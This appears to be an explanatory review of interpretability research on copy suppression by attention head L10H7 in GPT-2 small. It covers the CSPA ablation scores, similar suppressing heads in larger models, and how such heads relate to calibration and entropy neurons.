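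McDougall and colleagues found that in 42% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was related to the attended one. The researchers counted two tokens as related if they differ only in capitals, a leading space or a plural ending, or if they share a root, as "drive" and "driver" do. They also counted fragments that GPT-2 produces when it splits a word, such as "keley" from "Berkeley".

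If the 42% refers to the same pairs as the 78.24% above, L10H7 suppressed the attended token more than any other in only about 36% of them. The share rises to about 74% if we include cases where it suppressed a related token most.

Part of the reason is that the vectors for " prison" and " prisons" point in partly the same direction, so writing against one also suppresses the other. The average cosine similarity between the attended token and the related token that was suppressed more was 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. That isn't enough to explain the result, because if the head wrote exactly against the attended token's vector, a related token with a similarity of 0.52 would be suppressed more than the attended token only if its own vector were almost twice as long. The OV weights must be doing something more specific to related forms.

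McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest calling the behaviour "semantic copy suppression". The name is a little broad for the evidence, since their definition covers forms and fragments of the same word but not synonyms such as "jail" and "prison".

### Function words

The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words, including " of", " that", " the", " in", " to" and " their". McDougall and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the tokens that failed the OV test and found many connecting words and few nouns. Their appendix on these exceptions gives the share of suppressed tokens as 92.59%, which leaves 3,724 failures. The main text gives 84.70%, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference.

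The exception for function words makes sense if the head corrects naive copying. One "Adobe" in a text makes another much more likely, so earlier layers can improve predictions by copying it, but they will sometimes copy it in the wrong place. An earlier " the" barely helps predict where the next one will come, and if earlier layers therefore don't copy function words, the head has nothing to correct.

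Another explanation is more mechanical. Function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than other tokens in GPT-2 small, so a head that wrote against " the" as strongly as against " love" would still lower the logit of " the" by less. Elhelo and Geva warn about the same problem in their matrices, where tokens with long vectors can dominate the top of the rankings. McDougall and colleagues add that short vectors may make the model less confident when it predicts function words. That would fit the idea that negative heads exist to reduce overconfidence, so the exception doesn't show which account of the head is right.

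## How much of L10H7 copy suppression explains

The weight analysis describes an idealised head that receives a single prediction and attends to a single token. To find out how much of the real head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and measured how much the model's predictions changed. By their main measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's behaviour, but other measures in the paper range from 25% to 95%, depending on which part of the mechanism they test and how they count errors.

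### The direct path

L10H7 is easier to study than most heads because it mostly writes directly to the logits. Its direct effect on the loss (0.0102) is more than six times its indirect effect (0.0016). Both are small compared with the model's average loss of about 3.03, as expected for one head out of 144. The paper's main figure gives the direct effect as 0.0102, but a footnote puts it above 0.05, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

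About half of the indirect effect runs through L11H10, the other negative head. When McDougall and colleagues left that connection intact and cut the other indirect routes, the loss rose by only 0.0008. Their explanation is that cutting the connection causes double suppression. Normally, L10H7 lowers " love" first, so L11H10 receives a weaker prediction of " love" and suppresses it less. With the connection cut, L11H10 suppresses " love" at full strength, on top of L10H7's suppression. However, the output distribution as a whole moved almost as far with the connection intact as with it cut, which fits this explanation less neatly.

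They then set the indirect routes aside. The 76.9% is therefore a share of the head's direct effect, not of everything the head does.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

At a given position D, the head's output is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. Write r_S for the contribution from token S, which already includes the attention weight. McDougall and colleagues changed these contributions in two steps:

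1. **OV part.** Project r_S onto the unembedding vector of S. Keep the result if it points against that vector, and otherwise set it to zero.
2. **QK part.** Rank the tokens in the text by how strongly the model predicts each of them at D, using the logit lens. Keep the contributions from the top 5% and replace the rest with their averages.

In "All's fair in love and", the first step reduces the contribution of " love" from a vector of 768 numbers to a single number, the amount by which the head suppresses " love". The second step keeps this contribution because the model strongly predicts " love" at the position of " and". In a text of 200 tokens, the second step would keep only ten contributions. McDougall and colleagues call the procedure copy suppression-preserving ablation, or CSPA.

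The second step discards attention to unlikely tokens but keeps the head's real attention weights for the likely ones, so it doesn't test why the head attended to them.

### Scoring the ablation

To score CSPA, McDougall and colleagues compared the model's output distribution π with the distribution π′ after the ablation. They used the KL divergence,

D(π‖π′) = Σ_t π(t) · log(π(t) / π′(t))

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They averaged it over OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for a baseline that mean-ablates the head's whole direct effect (MA). The share of the effect explained is

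1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

A score of 100% means that nothing was lost by keeping only copy suppression, and 0% means that CSPA did as much damage as removing the direct effect altogether. Here is an invented example for a single position:

| Next token | Full model | CSPA | Direct effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| " war" | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| " love" | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Anything else | 20% | 20% | 20% |

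D_MA = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.4) = 0.105

D_CSPA = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.3) = 0.028

The score is 1 − 0.028/0.105, or 73%, even though CSPA has restored only half of the head's effect on the probabilities. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so an error half as large counts about a quarter as much. If the errors were equally large everywhere, a score of 76.9% would correspond to restoring only about 52% of each change. Real errors are uneven, so this is a rough guide, but reading 76.9% as the share of the head's effect that CSPA restores would overstate it.

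The OV part alone scored 81.1% and the QK part alone 95.2%. These are losses of 18.9 and 4.8 points, which together slightly exceed the 23.1 points that the combined ablation loses. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the OV part, which reduces each contribution to one direction. Some of that loss is probably suppression of related words. When the head attends to " prisons" and suppresses " prison", projecting onto " prisons" keeps only the overlap between the two.

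McDougall and colleagues also sorted the completions into 100 groups by how much removing the head's direct effect changed the output. In the group with the largest change, CSPA scored 88.1%. Copy suppression therefore describes the head best on the completions where the head affects the output most.

### Scores based on the loss

KL divergence measures how much the head changes the output, whether or not the change helps. McDougall and colleagues also computed the score from changes in the loss. They got 82% when they averaged the signed changes and 45% when they averaged the absolute values.

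The difference arises because errors in opposite directions cancel in the first average. Suppose the text has just two tokens, and the head helps on one and hurts on the other:

| | Change in loss where the head helps | Change in loss where the head hurts | Average with signs | Average absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | +0.50 | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| CSPA | +0.26 | −0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
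| Score | | | 80% | 44% |

CSPA is off by about half on both tokens, but scores 80% on the signed average. Errors could often cancel this way in real text, because L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them. Heads that aren't negative also make predictions worse fairly often. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers do direct harm on more than a quarter of completions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, do harm on most completions but still help on average.

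The 82% figure supports the claim that copy suppression accounts for most of the head's net benefit to the model, but the 45% figure is a problem for the stronger claim that copy suppression accounts for most of what the head does token by token.

McDougall and colleagues reply that the low score probably comes from the many completions where the head isn't very useful. In the 1% of completions with the most extreme changes in loss, the absolute score rises to 73.3%. They also point to a flaw in KL divergence, which barely changes when the probability of an unlikely token changes. If removing the head cuts a token's probability from 0.02% to 0.01%, the loss rises by 0.69 when that token comes next, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0001. CSPA discards many such effects because it keeps only contributions from tokens the model predicts fairly strongly. This explanation fits their data,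 in which more completions show a large change in loss and almost no KL divergence than the reverse.

The squaring probably matters too. In the " war" example, CSPA scored 73% by KL divergence, but it scores 55% by the loss if " war" comes next.

### The same test on other heads

If CSPA measures copy suppression, it should give low scores to heads that do something else. McDougall and colleagues applied CSPA to every head in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest, but the OV and QK ablations also recovered more than 50% for many other heads.

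This weakens the 95.2% figure in particular as evidence. Any head that attends to words the model is about to predict can score highly on the QK part, including the name movers, which copy those words. A high score is therefore necessary for copy suppression but not sufficient. The weight analysis distinguishes the two kinds of head by showing whether a head raises or lowers the logits of the words it attends to.

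McDougall and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said they were working on a stricter version of the QK part, which they expected to give other heads lower scores. L10H7 also did much worse on a stricter test.

### Computing attention from the prediction alone

Under copy suppression, the head attends to " love" because the residual stream contains a prediction of " love". In the simplest form of the account, that prediction is the part of the stream along the unembedding vector of " love". McDougall and colleagues tested this by recomputing the head's attention score for each token in the text, using only the part of the stream along that token's unembedding vector. They did not change the OV circuit.

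This recovered only 25% of the head's effect by KL divergence, compared with 95.2% in the other test, but the two tests measure different things. The 95.2% result shows that L10H7 gets most of its effect from tokens the model is predicting. The 25% result shows that the size of those predictions, read along the unembedding vectors, is not enough to work out where the head will attend.

Many of the worst failures involved proper nouns. The real head gave its highest attention to a capitalised word nine times as often as the recomputed version did. So McDougall and colleagues made two changes:

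- They projected onto the space spanned by a token and its related forms, so a prediction of " prison" could draw attention to " prisons".
- They learned a scaling factor and an offset for the attention score of every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers in all, and tested the result on separate text.

The score rose to 61%, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the learned numbers can encode facts about the head that copy suppression doesn't predict, such as a preference for names. The paper concedes that the result "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions".

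In 57 of 6,000 cases, the improved version still differed from the model by a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of those, the real head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that the projection misses some cases of copy suppression, not that the head is doing an unrelated job. That is plausible for the 39, but attention to a capitalised word doesn't establish that the model was predicting it.

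### The unexplained part of the query

Any vector in the residual stream is the sum of a part along a chosen token's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't affect that token's logit, so in the simplest account it should have no effect on L10H7.

McDougall and colleagues checked this on IOI sentences. They took the difference between L10H7's attention scores for the correct name and for the first occurrence of the repeated name,

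Δs = qᵀ · W_QK · (k_IO − k_S)

where q is the stream at the last token and the two k vectors are the streams at the names. Because q is a sum of component outputs, Δs splits into one term per component. The largest terms came from the name movers L9H6 and L9H9. When the researchers split each of these terms again, the part perpendicular to the correct name's unembedding vector contributed slightly more than the part along it.

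The part along the unembedding vector still has a causal effect. Adding extra copies of just this part of L9H9's output to the negative heads' queries made the heads attend more to the correct name. So the simple account is right about this input but omits another that is at least as large on this task.

The result was similar on ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues took the completions where L10H7 mattered most and looked at the two tokens it attended to most. When they kept only the part of the query along each token's unembedding vector, attention to that token often fell a lot. They then kept only the perpendicular part instead, and the drops in the two tests were correlated across prompts.

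The researchers use this correlation to defend their claim that L10H7 has one main role. If the head sometimes attended to a token for a wholly different reason, there should be prompts where removing the perpendicular part destroys the attention and removing the prediction does nothing. Such prompts were rare, which makes a separate second role less likely, at least among the completions where the head matters most. The researchers say they don't know what the perpendicular part represents. One clue is that the name movers, which write large predictions of a name, also write the important perpendicular part.

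The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, at the attended position. Replacing the input there with only the token's effective embedding lowered attention by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The drop was 0.06 when the replacement came from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and the start of the text. So attention also depends on some context at the attended word.

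McDougall and colleagues open their 2023 preprint by presenting L10H7 as a head with "one main role across the entire training distribution". They open the 2024 version with copy suppression as a motif, meaning a pattern that may recur in other heads, and list their poor understanding of the head's query as a main limitation. They still claim that "at least 76.9%" of the head's role is copy suppression. The evidence supports copy suppression as the main role where the head has a large effect, but "at least" is too strong because a test that also required copy suppression to explain the head's attention recovered 61%.

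### Later checks of L10H7

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) tested the same two negative heads on prompts that name a country, such as "The capital of France is". As copy suppression predicts, the heads mainly suppressed the country's name, which was already in the prompt, although at first they seemed to suppress the correct answer. Replacing their outputs with averages that didn't identify the country eased the suppression of the country's name in layer 10 but raised the probability of the answer only slightly.

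Sparse autoencoders, which assume nothing about copying, provided another check. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one for each layer of GPT-2 small, using the combined outputs of that layer's 12 heads. Each feature is a direction with one slice per head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes. L10H7 contributed most to the layer 10 features that suppress a token because it appeared earlier in the text. The method is independent of the earlier work, but Conmy and Nanda worked on both papers.

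Kissane and colleagues also inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. They confirmed by ablation that L10H2 both copies digits and completes web addresses. Removing it raised the loss on each task more than removing any other head in its layer did.

Their table of notable heads lists six from layer 10, and L10H7 isn't among them. This is weak evidence against L10H7 having a single role, because the table covers only selected heads and the late-layer autoencoders may have missed the relevant features. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the real outputs in late layers with reconstructed ones, the IOI logit difference rose, as it does when the negative heads are missing. They suspected the reconstructions had lost the negative heads' effect but didn't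 investigate. Late layers may need a separate feature for each name, and rare features are hard for an autoencoder to learn.

Other methods also suggest that a head may have roles beyond the one in its label. Elhelo and Geva found other relations in L10H7's weights. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the weights of the three name movers into separate directions and reports several distinct functions in each head.

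The newest decomposition may help identify the perpendicular signal. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split all 72 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. Each component reads one direction and writes another, so they could estimate which components feed which. On the standard IOI prompt, the S-inhibition head L8H6 feeds the query side of the negative heads. L8H6's output components include two that promote pronouns and one that is active when the next token is a name, but none of these three predicts "Mary" in particular.

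If L10H7 uses a general signal that a name is coming, that signal could be part of what the projections miss, and would help explain why they fail so often on capitalised words. This is only a guess. Cao and colleagues traced the circuit on a single prompt, and McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers, not L8H6, contributed most to the attention scores they decomposed.

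## Heads that suppress repetition in other models

Wang and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 lower the logit of the correct next token when a sequence of random tokens repeats. Some months earlier, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had noticed heads in larger models that seemed to do the same (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022).

### Anti-induction heads

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. If a text mentions "Barack Obama" and later repeats "Barack", an induction head at the second "Barack" attends to "Obama" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

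Olsson and colleagues identified these heads with two scores, both measured on random tokens so that ordinary grammar and word meanings couldn't help:

- **Prefix matching.** They repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much attention a head paid to the token that induction would predict next.
- **Copying.** They projected the head's output onto the unembedding vectors and measured how much of the rise in logits went to the attended token. The score runs from −1, if the head raises only other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the attended one.

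Induction heads score well on both prefix matching and copying. Olsson and colleagues mention, in a list of unexplained curiosities, that their models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads with good prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores, which they call "anti-copying prefix-search" heads. Only two models in the series were that deep, with 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

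A negative copying score is weak evidence of suppression. The score sets all lowered logits to zero before comparing tokens, so it can't measure how far a head lowers anything. A head could get a negative score by lowering the attended token's logit, or by leaving it unchanged and raising others. Olsson and colleagues also ablated heads only in models of up to six layers, so they never ablated one of these heads.

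### Comparing scores on two tasks

McDougall and colleagues renamed these heads "anti-induction heads" and suspected that they performed copy suppression. At the second "Barack", induction heads write a prediction of "Obama" into the residual stream. A copy suppression head in a later layer would respond by attending to the earlier "Obama" and lowering that prediction. It would look like an anti-induction head even though it doesn't search for the first "Barack".

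They tested this on several model families, including GPT, Pythia and SoLU (small research models named after their activation function). They scored each head on repeated random tokens and on the IOI task. The score was the head's direct effect on the correct token with the sign reversed, so a head that lowers "Mary" by 1.2 scores +1.2 on IOI. Among heads with positive scores on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated. They found suppressing heads in models as large as Pythia-6.9B.

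Simple anti-induction would behave differently from copy suppression on the IOI task. In the sentence about Mary and John, the final "to" also occurs earlier, in "went to the store", where "the" follows it. A head that looked for the earlier "to" and suppressed whatever followed it would suppress "the" but not "Mary". The random-token task has no names or grammar, but in both tasks the model is predicting a token that already appears in the text, which is what triggers copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues conclude that one algorithm produces both behaviours, and that studying either task alone could mislead researchers into thinking that the head uses details of that task.

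The correlation supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. The scores measure how much a head lowers a token, not why the head attended to it. A head that spread its attention over many earlier tokens and lowered all of them could score above zero on both tasks. Some heads also write larger vectors than others, which would make their two scores rise together even if the heads were suppressing for different reasons. The correlation also includes only heads that scored positive on both tasks, so it leaves out any that suppress on just one.

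A stronger test would remove the induction heads on the first task and the name movers on the second, then check whether the same later head stops suppressing. McDougall and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the larger models.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes "copy-suppressing" heads in small transformers trained to sort lists. Their direct effects look similar to those of L10H7, but they work in parallel with the copying heads and can't receive those heads' output, so they can't be correcting a copying head's prediction as L10H7 does.

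McDougall and colleagues also tested heads on ordinary text, using positions in OpenWebText where the model's top prediction, read with the logit lens, was a token that had already appeared. They measured how much each head suppressed that token by attending to it, and compared this with the head's score on repeated random tokens. No head suppressed in one setting and copied in the other. But some heads suppressed in only one setting, so a head's score on random tokens doesn't reliably predict what it does on real text.

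### Weaker suppression in Llama-2

The largest models in this comparison were Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their clearest suppressing heads were L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model. Both had much smaller direct effects than the strongest heads in the smaller models. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread suppression across more of them. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

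On the IOI task, the direct effects were smaller still, and the heads didn't split into one group that raises the correct name and another that lowers it. McDougall and colleagues think Llama-2 may do the task in a qualitatively different way, perhaps without attending directly to the correct name from the end of the sentence.

The difference may come from the embedding matrices as well as from model size. The strongest negative heads in the study were in GPT-2 small and in GPT models trained at Stanford, all of which use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, whereas Llama-2 uses two separate matrices.

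Other evidence on spreading is mixed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that circuits in larger models need more components. But *Forbidden Facts* (2023) tested Llama-2 chat models that were told not to give the correct answer to a factual prompt, and found little change with size. The full suppression effect took 36 components in the 13B model and 34 in the 70B model. Following an instruction is a different task from avoiding a naive copy, so this result doesn't settle whether copy suppression spreads.

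### A negative head that helps in GPT-2 medium

GPT-2 medium is the next size up from GPT-2 small, with 24 layers of 16 heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the IOI analysis on it in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and found mostly the same circuit. The circuit had one active negative head, L19H1, which lowered the wrong name's score.

One prompt from Merullo and colleagues describes Matthew and Robert enjoying themselves at school, and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". L19H1 attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the logit for "Robert", which helps the model answer "Matthew". When Merullo and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits, L19H1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head. L19H1 is a negative head because it lowers the logit of the token it attends to, but its attribution on the logit difference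 is positive.

It's unclear whether L19H1 does copy suppression. Several mover heads in earlier layers are already copying "Matthew", so a head that worked like L10H7 should attend to "Matthew". Merullo and colleagues found that L19H1's queries depend mainly on three heads, L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9, which are mostly different from the heads that direct the movers. They saw no obvious pattern in what L16H0 and L18H2 attend to. L19H1 might be responding to a leftover prediction of "Robert", or to a signal that "Robert" is a repeat, and their experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

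McDougall and colleagues' IOI score would probably miss a head like this, because the score only counts lowering of the correct name. Such heads may be fairly common. *Copying Before Suppression* found by ablation that, in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the head that helps most also attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers it.

Merullo and colleagues then tried a second task, in which the prompt describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. L19H1 was nearly inactive. It typically gave less than 5% of its attention to the colours. Most of its attention went to the first token of the prompt, which is often a sign that a head is inactive.

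When they then forced L19H1 to split its attention evenly between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. So the head's OV circuit can suppress colours as well as names, but its original attention pattern kept it from helping. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the head should attend, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could use the head this way by itself.

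### Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen

There is little evidence on copy suppression in newer models. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full set of tests used on L10H7 on a head in Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen. Several studies have found related kinds of suppression.

The closest match comes from *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025), which studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Yan and Jia asked the models to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed the cases where all three answers were right. After "Beijing" and "Shanghai", for example, the model has to name a third Chinese city without repeating either.

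Both models first raise the logits of all three answers, mainly through their MLPs. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers those answers' logits again. Yan and Jia showed this by summing the outputs of all the heads in a layer when they attended to an earlier answer, then projecting the sum onto the unembedding vectors. The sequence matches the three steps of copy suppression.

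The late MLPs then lower the logits of the earlier answers further. When Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last token to an earlier answer, the MLPs suppressed that answer less. If Llama-2 works the same way, the small direct effects of its heads would understate how much they suppress, because direct logit attribution credits the MLPs with any suppression the heads cause through them.

Blocking attention shows that the MLPs rely on it, but not that the attention responds to a prediction. Testing that would require stopping the model from predicting "Beijing" and checking whether the suppression goes away.

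Yan and Jia also looked for specialised heads. They counted a head as promoting if its logit for the country or any of the answers was more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, and as suppressing if any of those logits was more than one standard deviation below it. Heads that often did one also tended to do the other, so most seem to contribute to both recall and suppression. However, a head that writes large vectors will cross both thresholds more often, and a head that lowers the logit for "Beijing" while slightly raising the one for "Guangzhou" can count as both. The result doesn't rule out a few heads that mainly suppress.

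The best causal evidence from a newer model comes from Gao and Gao, who ablated the label-suppressing heads in Qwen3-4B. They chose heads that suppress whichever label came last, which may not be the label the model was about to copy.

Two 2026 papers on negation found a different kind of suppression. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) replaced the outputs of five selected heads in Gemma 3 12B with the outputs they would have had without the negation. This moved the model 21.4% of the way back to its original answer, compared with 2.1% for random sets of five heads. In Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%. At least one of the 12B heads suppresses forms of the original answer, such as "Red". But that answer need not appear in the prompt, so the head may have no earlier copy to attend to.

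*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found only weak suppression by attention in Llama-3.1-8B, which mostly handles negation by building up the new answer.

Even direct studies of the IOI task in newer models can miss negative heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads one at a time in three Qwen2.5 models and ranked them by how far the logit difference fell. This ranking puts any head that lowers the correct name's logit at the bottom. Venkatesh noted that removing a random middle-layer head as a control sometimes increased the logit difference, but didn't look into why.

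## Negative heads and calibration

A model is well calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% come next about 70% of the time. If they come next less often, it is overconfident. Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later measured whether L10H7 and similar heads make GPT-2 small less overconfident. Most of their evidence suggests that the heads do, although one sentence in their paper says the opposite.

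### When lowering a likely token reduces the loss

Suppose a model gives some token a probability of 0.9 in many similar contexts, but the token comes next in only 70% of them. If there is only one alternative, the average loss in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is

−0.7 · log 0.9 − 0.3 · log 0.1 = 0.76

If the model gave the likely token a probability of 0.7, the average loss would be 0.61. The logit difference between the two tokens would fall from 2.20 to 0.85, so a late head could make this correction by lowering the likely token's logit by 1.35.

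Any cut of less than about 2.5 gives a lower loss than no cut, so the amount doesn't have to be exactly right. A larger cut makes the model so underconfident that its loss would be lower without the head.

Suppose the model assigns probability p to a token that comes next with frequency q. The slope of the average loss with respect to that token's logit is p − q, so lowering the logit slightly reduces the loss if p is greater than q and increases it if p is less than q. A head that lowers the logits of copied tokens is therefore useful only where earlier layers make those tokens too likely.

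In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument to explain why language models become calibrated without being trained for it. If a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them, it can reduce its loss by giving its top answer less probability on those questions. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a certain family would reduce its loss, and they assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. Copy suppression could be one of these, but the theory doesn't require any particular component to make the adjustment.

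### Entropy and overconfidence in GPT-2 small

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are:

H = −Σ_t p(t) · log p(t)

McDougall and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the entropy of the final output by subtracting the head's output from the final logits and calculating how much the entropy changed. Most heads lowered entropy, as one might expect, since training rewards a model for concentrating probability on the right token. L10H7 stood out most among the heads that raised it, and L11H10 and L8H10 also had noticeable effects.

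The increase in entropy from L10H7 follows almost directly from copy suppression, so it isn't separate evidence about calibration. A small cut in a token's logit raises entropy whenever the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the model's output distribution, and L10H7 mostly lowers the logits of tokens that the model is predicting. Higher entropy improves calibration only if the model was overconfident.

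McDougall and colleagues therefore built a score for overconfidence:

1. Plot how often predictions come true against the probability the model gave them. This is the calibration curve, and for a perfectly calibrated model it is a diagonal line.
2. Subtract the diagonal, which leaves the model's calibration error at each probability. Call this f.
3. Do the same for an imaginary model that is always completely certain. Call the result g.
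4. Measure how closely f resembles g, using a normalised inner product.

The score is roughly ∫f·g / ∫g². It is 1 for a model that is always certain and 0 for a perfectly calibrated one. A score of 0 doesn't guarantee good calibration, because overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others. The researchers recalculated the score with each head's direct effect removed, then reversed the sign of the change to get the head's effect.

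According to the caption of the resulting figure, L10H7 decreases overconfidence and most other heads increase it. But according to the text, removing L10H7's direct effect pushes the model "from net over-confident to net under-confident". These statements conflict, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. Both also appear in McDougall and colleagues' first preprint, from October 2023, so the conflict didn't arise during revision.

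The caption is more plausible. L10H7 raises entropy, so removing it makes the model's predictions more concentrated, and the paper later suggests that negative heads reduce overconfidence. The sentence may have its two terms swapped. If so, GPT-2 small is slightly underconfident with L10H7 and overconfident without it, which would mean that the head overcorrects. The direction of its effect would then be clear, but only the actual scores would show whether it improves calibration, and by how much.

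### Completions that L10H7 makes worse

The near-even split between completions that L10H7 helps and those it harms may seem to count against the idea that the head improves calibration, but even a perfect correction can make most predictions worse. Here are two invented cases in which a head lowers a token's probability to exactly the right level:

| Probability before | Probability after, and how often the token comes next | Predictions made worse | Predictions improved | Average benefit |
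|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 70%, by 0.25 nats each | 30%, by 1.10 nats each | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10%, by 0.69 nats each | 90%, by 0.12 nats each | 0.04 |

When the suppressed token is usually right, the head often makes predictions slightly worse but prevents a few large losses. When the token is usually wrong, the head often improves predictions slightly but causes a few large losses. A head that suppresses both kinds of token could easily harm about as many completions as it helps. We can therefore infer little about calibration from the number of harmful completions unless we also know how likely the suppressed tokens were.

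L8H10 and L9H5, the two heads that harm most completions but help on average, resemble the first case. L8H10 is also one of the three heads that raise entropy, but McDougall and colleagues don't list L9H5 among the negative heads.

They also caution that the heads' effect on overconfidence may be only a by-product of correcting naive copying. If so, "calibration heads" would be a misleading name. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour when the model has made a copied token too likely, because lowering that token's probability corrects both the copying and the overconfidence.

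General calibration and copy suppression differ for tokens that aren't in the text. If a model is overconfident about " war" before the word has appeared, L10H7 has no earlier " war" to attend to. A general calibration mechanism should still be able to lower the prediction, but copy suppression can't. This favours copy suppression, the narrower description of what the head does. It doesn't explain why training produced this behaviour, though in a 160-million-parameter model *Copying Before Suppression* detected copying by step 1,800 and suppression only by step 6,000.

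### Neurons that lower confidence in every token

GPT-2 small does have components that reduce confidence in general. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons", single units in the last MLP layer. These neurons write large vectors that barely affect any token's logit directly, because they point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

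An entropy neuron writes vectors that make the residual stream larger. The model divides by the size of the stream before unembedding, so all the logits shrink and the probabilities become more even. The neuron therefore lowers the model's confidence without favouring any particular token.

The table compares this with copy suppression, using an invented example with the prompt "All's fair in love and". The head lowers the logit of " love" by 1.35, while the neuron multiplies every logit by 0.6.

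| | " love" | " war" | " in" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| With copy suppression | 28% | 54% | 18% | 1.00 |
| With an entropy neuron | 50% | 33% | 17% | 1.01 |

Copy suppression and the neuron raise entropy by nearly the same amount, so an entropy measurement alone would not distinguish them. Copy suppression makes " war" the top prediction, while the neuron lowers the probability of " love" but leaves it in first place.

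Direct logit attribution misses most of what entropy neurons do, because it holds the size of the residual stream fixed. Stolfo and colleagues showed this by mean-ablating each neuron on 25,600 tokens of web text, first letting the size of the stream change and then holding it fixed. Holding the size fixed did not significantly change the ablation's effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

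The clearest evidence of hedging comes from one of these neurons, number 2378 in layer 11. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activity at the average, the loss fell slightly where the model's predictions were correct and rose sharply where they were confident but wrong. In one text, the model gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron limited the loss when a different token came next.

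The same neuron is also active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages, repeated each one, and capped the neuron's activity during the repeat at its average from the first pass. Entropy fell by up to 70%. When they effectively switched off three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token, the neuron's activity dropped almost to its first-pass level. So the induction heads that copy from earlier text also help to activate a neuron that reduces confidence. Copying is always right in these passages, so reducing confidence mostly hurts predictions there, as L10H7's suppression does on repeated random tokens.

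Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia-410M moves the model's output toward the overall token frequencies, which serve as a fallback when the model is uncertain. It does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones, so the researchers infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies. Which tokens this neuron suppresses depends on how common they are in general, whereas L10H7 responds to tokens in the current text.

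### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has found entropy neurons in newer models. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that ablating the 30 strongest entropy neurons in several models consistently lowered the entropy of their answers. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also inhibit copying by ablating them in models given prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, they ablated 12 neurons. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the copied word, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers that had matched the model's knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets. Across all models, the highest rate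 they report of switching to the copied word is 6.2%, in Llama-3-8B.

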